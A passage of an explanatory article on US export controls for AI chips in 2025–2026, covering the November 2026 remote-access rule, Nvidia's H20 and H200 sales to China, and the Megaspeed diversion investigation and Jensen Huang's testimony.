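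The draft differed sharply from the simple, permissive system BIS had promised. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the draft would have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world. Freifeld (2026) described a document that might have required foreign countries to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees to receive 200,000 chips or more. After the withdrawal, an official told Freifeld that the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft".

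Within a year of denouncing worldwide licensing, the Trump administration considered its own version, which would have used licences as leverage for investment, much as some observers had predicted in January 2025. Nvidia had succeeded against a particular Biden rule in May 2025, but whether Washington should control chip sales to friendly countries remained unsettled.

### The rule of November 2026

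BIS (2026) announced the eventual replacement rule on November 15 and described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Huang, who had by then resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. But work on new controls had begun earlier. Over the summer, the *Tom's Hardware* article *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had reported that officials might share a cut-down diffusion rule with industry as soon as September.

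The regulation, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. It refers to AI throughout as "Super Intelligence", as a Trump executive order requires. It is an interim final rule, like the AI Diffusion Rule.

Its main new control concerns remote access, the use of chips in a foreign data centre over a network. Earlier controls followed the chips themselves, so a Chinese company that could not buy them could often rent time on them abroad. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, gives the example of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore suspected of selling such access to Chinese customers. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or the other embargoed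 countries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP in total, across one data centre or several linked ones. In H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

That is 95 servers of eight chips each, a small cluster by the standards of 2026. The control also applies if a data centre takes on such customers long after the original sale. Data centres that already served them above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each user sees.

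The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. The commerce secretary can add other countries. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS also narrowed the ways chip factories can show that an order for advanced chips needs no licence, a change that relates to the second gap McGuire had identified.

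BIS finally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, lists among the deletions the worldwide licence requirement, the national caps, the exceptions for partner countries and small orders, and all the controls on model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept two parts. One is an exception that lets companies send chips abroad for certain manufacturing work. The other, more important part is US jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with US technology, whatever their destination. Since TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips largely in Taiwan, this gives BIS a legal basis for controlling chips that never pass through the United States.

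### Its reach compared with the AI Diffusion Rule

| | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where chip exports need a licence | Worldwide, with an exception for partner countries | Countries covered before 2025, plus five more |
| National caps | Yes, for most countries | None |
| American companies' data centres abroad | Trusted status, with limits by country | Exempt in the five countries, with reporting |
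| Chinese customers using chips remotely | Limits on training the most advanced models | Licence above 12 million TPP |
| Model weights | Licence for the most advanced closed models | No control |
| Time before companies had to comply | Four months | None for most new exports |

For Nvidia, the new rule covers far fewer countries. Buyers in Poland, Switzerland, Israel, Mexico and India face no cap and ordinarily need no licence. The older licence requirement, which predates Biden's last week in office, still covers Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

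In Southeast Asia the new rule can be stricter. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Malaysian company could have bought about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and BIS would have presumed approval for larger orders below the national cap. Now the company needs a licence for any number. The cost to Nvidia is hard to estimate. Customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for 18% of its revenue in the year to January 2025, but Nvidia said that shipments to Singapore itself made up less than 2%.

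The AI Diffusion Rule would mostly have left alone sales to data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies for work other than training the most advanced models. The remote-access control threatens those sales too. The new rule depends on who the customers are, rather than capping the number of chips a country can have. This targets Chinese access better but is harder to enforce, because a regulator can count chips at a border more easily than it can check who is using them.

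Finkle's complaint about procedure applies at least as well to this rule. BIS again published no draft for comment, and companies had four days to comply after seeing the text, except for a 30-day allowance for some goods already in transit. Comments are open until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster expects major effects on several industries and calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of past data-centre arrangements "contestable".

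The exemption for American companies also raises again Nvidia's earlier concern about favouring cloud providers that design their own chips. A Malaysian cloud company needs a licence to buy Nvidia's chips, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft can install them in Malaysia if their suppliers file reports.

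## The fights over selling the H20 and H200 to China

The rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule did not help Nvidia's sales to China. A month before the May 2025 announcement, the government had told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there. It imposed this requirement under older powers, which the rescission did not affect. Nvidia had to win back its Chinese business separately, and Huang led that effort himself.

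### A chip built to pass the 2023 limits

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the export-control thresholds set in October 2023. The chip performs about 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 148 by 16 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,370. The controls would have covered a chip of its size at a TPP of 2,400. The H20 was also below the cap on computing power per square millimetre of chip.

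The published rules did not limit memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads data from its memory. The H20 had higher memory bandwidth than the H100.

| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,370 | 15,800 | 15,800 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 4,000 | 3,350 | 4,800 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 96 | 80 | 141 |

Memory bandwidth matters most when people use a finished model. To produce each new word or part of a word, the chip generally has to read all of the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion weights stored at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read through those weights about 57 times a second (4,000 ÷ 70) and an H100 about 48 times. The H20 would therefore answer a single user faster, despite having less than a sixth of the H100's computing power. The H100 is faster when a server handles many users at once, because they share each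 reading of the weights and arithmetic then limits the speed. Training also depends mostly on arithmetic.

The H20 was weak for training models but good for running them, and demand for running them was growing quickly in early 2025. Nellis reported for Reuters that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had been ordering more H20s because cheap models from the Chinese startup DeepSeek were popular.

### The licence requirement of April 2025

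Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a securities filing that the government had told it on April 9 about the licence requirement. The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its speed of exchanging data with other chips, or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On April 14 it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. BIS can impose such a requirement by writing to a company, without changing the published thresholds, which is how the H20 came to need a licence even though it complied with them.

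The concern about supercomputers had some basis. A research group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* wrote that Tencent had probably broken existing limits on chips in supercomputers by installing H20s at a site for training a large model. BIS did not publicly confirm this inference.

On the day the government informed Nvidia of the H20 restrictions, NPR reported that the White House had dropped its plans to restrict the chip after Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago. If the dinner did delay the restrictions, it did so for less than a week.

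Nvidia first told investors to expect charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. The charge came to $4.5 billion because Nvidia could reuse some materials. The company reported that in the quarter ending April 27 it sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the restriction and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion in H20 sales the following quarter. The lost sales total about $10.5 billion in under four months, compared with $17.1 billion in revenue from China in the whole previous fiscal year.

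### The July reversal and the 15% deal

Huang met Trump on July 10, 2025 and then went to Beijing. On July 14 Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) attributes the reversal to intense lobbying by Huang. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, received a similar assurance for its China chip, the MI308.

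Lutnick instead linked the decision to trade talks in which China had agreed to resume exports of rare-earth magnets. Both accounts could be true. Huang was asking for something the administration had its own reasons to offer Beijing, so it is hard to say how much the lobbying achieved.

BIS did not start issuing the licences until August, after Huang met Trump again. Trump then confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales. He said he had asked for 20% and that Huang had negotiated him down.

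The deal had serious legal problems. The Constitution forbids Congress to tax "Articles exported from any State", and in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a federal harbour charge on exports because it did not match the cost of the services exporters received. A percentage of revenue has even less to do with the cost of processing a licence. The Export Control Reform Act also bars the government from charging a fee for considering a licence application. Defenders of the deal could reply that the companies had agreed to it. They could argue more persuasively that chips shipped from Taiwan are not exported from any American state, but that would not get around the ban on licence fees.

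No court had to decide whether the revenue share was legal, because the companies best placed to sue, Nvidia and AMD, wanted the licences. Nvidia told investors at the end of August that officials expected the government to receive 15% or more of the revenue from licensed sales but had published no regulation requiring it.

Another, simpler objection was that a payment to the Treasury did not reduce any threat the H20 posed to national security, and that without such a threat the government had little reason to hold up the licences.

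### Beijing discourages the H20

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the alleged risk that the H20 contained "backdoors", or hidden ways to track or control the chip. The regulator cited proposals in Congress to require location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence of any. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

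Lutnick may have made this worse. He had said on television in July that the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, and the *Financial Times* reported that the remark insulted senior Chinese officials. But Beijing had been promoting domestic chips for years and would probably have acted the same way without the remark.

Nvidia sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter ending in July. In the next quarter its total H20 sales were about $50 million, roughly 1% of its H20 sales in the quarter when the restriction began. The government's 15% share of that $50 million would have been $7.5 million at most. Huang said in October that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

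### The GAIN AI Act and the H200

Congress was meanwhile considering the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers such as Nvidia offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. The Republican senator Jim Banks sponsored it with Elizabeth Warren's support, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025.

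Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the bill would restrict competition wherever companies used "mainstream computing chips". Finkle had also relied on the word "mainstream" in January. Nvidia compared the bill to the AI Diffusion Rule, but the comparison was weak because the bill did not set up a worldwide licensing system. Amazon and Microsoft reportedly supported the bill, which would have given them priority over Chinese buyers. On December 3 Huang met Trump and Republican senators in Washington, and negotiators left the measure out of the final defence bill that month.

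Five days after those meetings, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government. This was a much larger concession than allowing H20 sales. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's computing power and more memory bandwidth, so it is good for both training and running models.

In January 2026 BIS wrote the change into its regulations. It would now consider applications case by case, rather than presume refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualified, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, did not. Exporters had to show that the sales would not cause shortages in the United States, and shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the amount sold to American customers. This limit partly served the purpose of the GAIN AI Act.

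An outside laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips before they went to China, which let the government collect its 25% as a tariff when they arrived from Taiwan. An import tariff avoids the most obvious constitutional objection to the 15% deal, although the chips were only passing through the country.

### How many chips BIS approved, and how many arrived

On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licence records. *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that by May 11 BIS had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's roughly comparable MI325X.

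An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so the approvals came to more than 17 times the computing power that the AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed a country like Poland over three years.

Tencent and its subsidiaries received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it considers tied to the Chinese military. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that the Pentagon added some buyers only after BIS had approved their licences. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) alleges that Nvidia asked to use what it calls "possible chip-smuggling fronts" as intermediaries. BIS replied that the release showed its transparency with Congress, and that the January rule imposed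 significant extra security requirements on applicants.

U.S. approval did not guarantee that the chips would reach China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries were labeled "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia described its deliveries as "limited shipments" after a review lasting more than half a year. Beijing was also an obstacle, at least at first. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officers had been told not to let the H200 in.

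Nvidia's revenue is the best measure of how many chips reached China. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter, which ended in October. At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, a plausible range for the H200, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, or about a tenth of the number approved for Nvidia and AMD together. These sales made up about 2% of the $115.8 billion in total revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

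On November 17, during the turmoil over Huang's resignation, Nvidia said it had stopped the shipments even though it had licence approvals. It also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast for the next quarter.

### Do sales to China hold Huawei back?

Huang argues that export bans help Huawei because Chinese developers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips will buy Huawei's, which funds its next generation of chips. In his view, these developers also move their software to Huawei's systems, which makes it harder for them to return to Nvidia, and Huawei could eventually sell its chips and software together abroad. Caputo and Curi (2026) write in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* that Huang largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips keeps it dependent on the United States.

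The effect of American chip sales to China depends largely on what limits Huawei. American sales take customers from Huawei if it is short of demand. But if it can't manufacture enough chips, it will sell everything it makes anyway, and each American chip adds to China's total. In 2025 the evidence favoured the view that manufacturing was the limit. Kessler estimated that Huawei would make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, less than a quarter of the number of American chips that BIS later approved for Chinese buyers.

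Beijing's conduct complicates both sides' arguments. It supports Huang's account of how sales work, because officials would have had less reason to discourage H20 purchases if those purchases did not hurt Chinese chipmakers. But a government that tells its companies to avoid American chips, even when they need them, is unlikely to let those companies stay dependent on them for long.

Critics care more about what China does with the chips in the meantime. Warren's main concern is military use. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), she accuses Huang of boosting Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk and of lying to justify the sales. Huang had argued in July 2025 that China's military would not rely on American chips because Washington could cut them off at any time. That fits poorly with the claim that selling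 chips will make China dependent on them. Huang could answer that ordinary companies will take risks that an army will not, but the same company can serve both civilian and military customers.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects advanced AI to give a decisive military and economic advantage to whoever leads in it, and regards chips as the main thing Chinese developers lack. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip bans rather than money. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared selling the H200 to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison is overblown, since most of these chips would run chatbots, shopping sites and the like. Anthropic would also benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. Neither point addresses Amodei's claim that Chinese developers lack chips, which Liang's statement supports.

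The critics have the better case for the next few years, because China's factories cannot yet replace what Nvidia would sell. Huang's argument is stronger over a decade or more, when lost customers and a rival software system could matter a great deal, but it is much harder to test.

### Megaspeed and the Commerce Department

By late 2026, the dispute extended beyond licensed sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that US investigators suspect of diverting restricted Nvidia chips to China. Huamani and Madhani (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, report that the Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation into possible export violations involving Megaspeed.

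In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, according to Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, although BIS had neither blacklisted the company nor sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence. If that is right, it helps Nvidia's case and raises the question of why BIS took neither step.

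On November 11, 2026, Caputo and Curi reported in Axios, citing six unnamed sources, that Trump had approved action against suspected diversion three times, in May, in August and on November 5, and that Lutnick had stalled it. At the November meeting, Lutnick allegedly warned that the controls would start a trade war with China. After Trump had decided, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back". A Commerce spokesperson denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest.

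Part of the story rests on more than anonymous sources. Bessent publicly expressed frustration that week with Commerce's delay in restricting Megaspeed. His department then helped write the November rule on remote access. After that, he said China needed no further chip restrictions. Trump said on November 20 that he had not lost confidence in Lutnick.

### Huang's resignation, return and testimony

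Huang resigned in the second week of November, after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence reportedly suspected of spying for China. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that month that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about the suspicion. Nvidia's board at first turned down Huang's offer to return. *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him by a unanimous vote on November 23. Trump, who had called for the reinstatement, took credit for it, saying the board had done "what we wanted them to do".

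On December 1, members of two House committees questioned Huang under oath for more than 11 hours. His prepared statement said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. According to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang conceded during the interview that some Nvidia chips had gone there. The Republican summary, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), contrasts this with his 2025 statement that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". It also says that Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why it had stopped, and that he repeatedly referred compliance questions to Teter.

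Two days later Huang conceded this in public, telling the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Nvidia had dismissed Anthropic's smuggling examples as "tall tales" nineteen months earlier.

Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the senators that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. But Nvidia's belief doesn't settle whether it is liable, because export law treats awareness of a high probability of diversion as knowledge, and a company can't escape liability by deliberately avoiding the facts. The investigations will have to establish whether Nvidia did that with Megaspeed.

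Huang also promised changes in his statement. Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and had developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. One of his stated principles was that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country, although Nvidia had spent the autumn of 2025 opposing a bill with much the same aim.

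The senators also wanted to hear from Lutnick. The committee authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.
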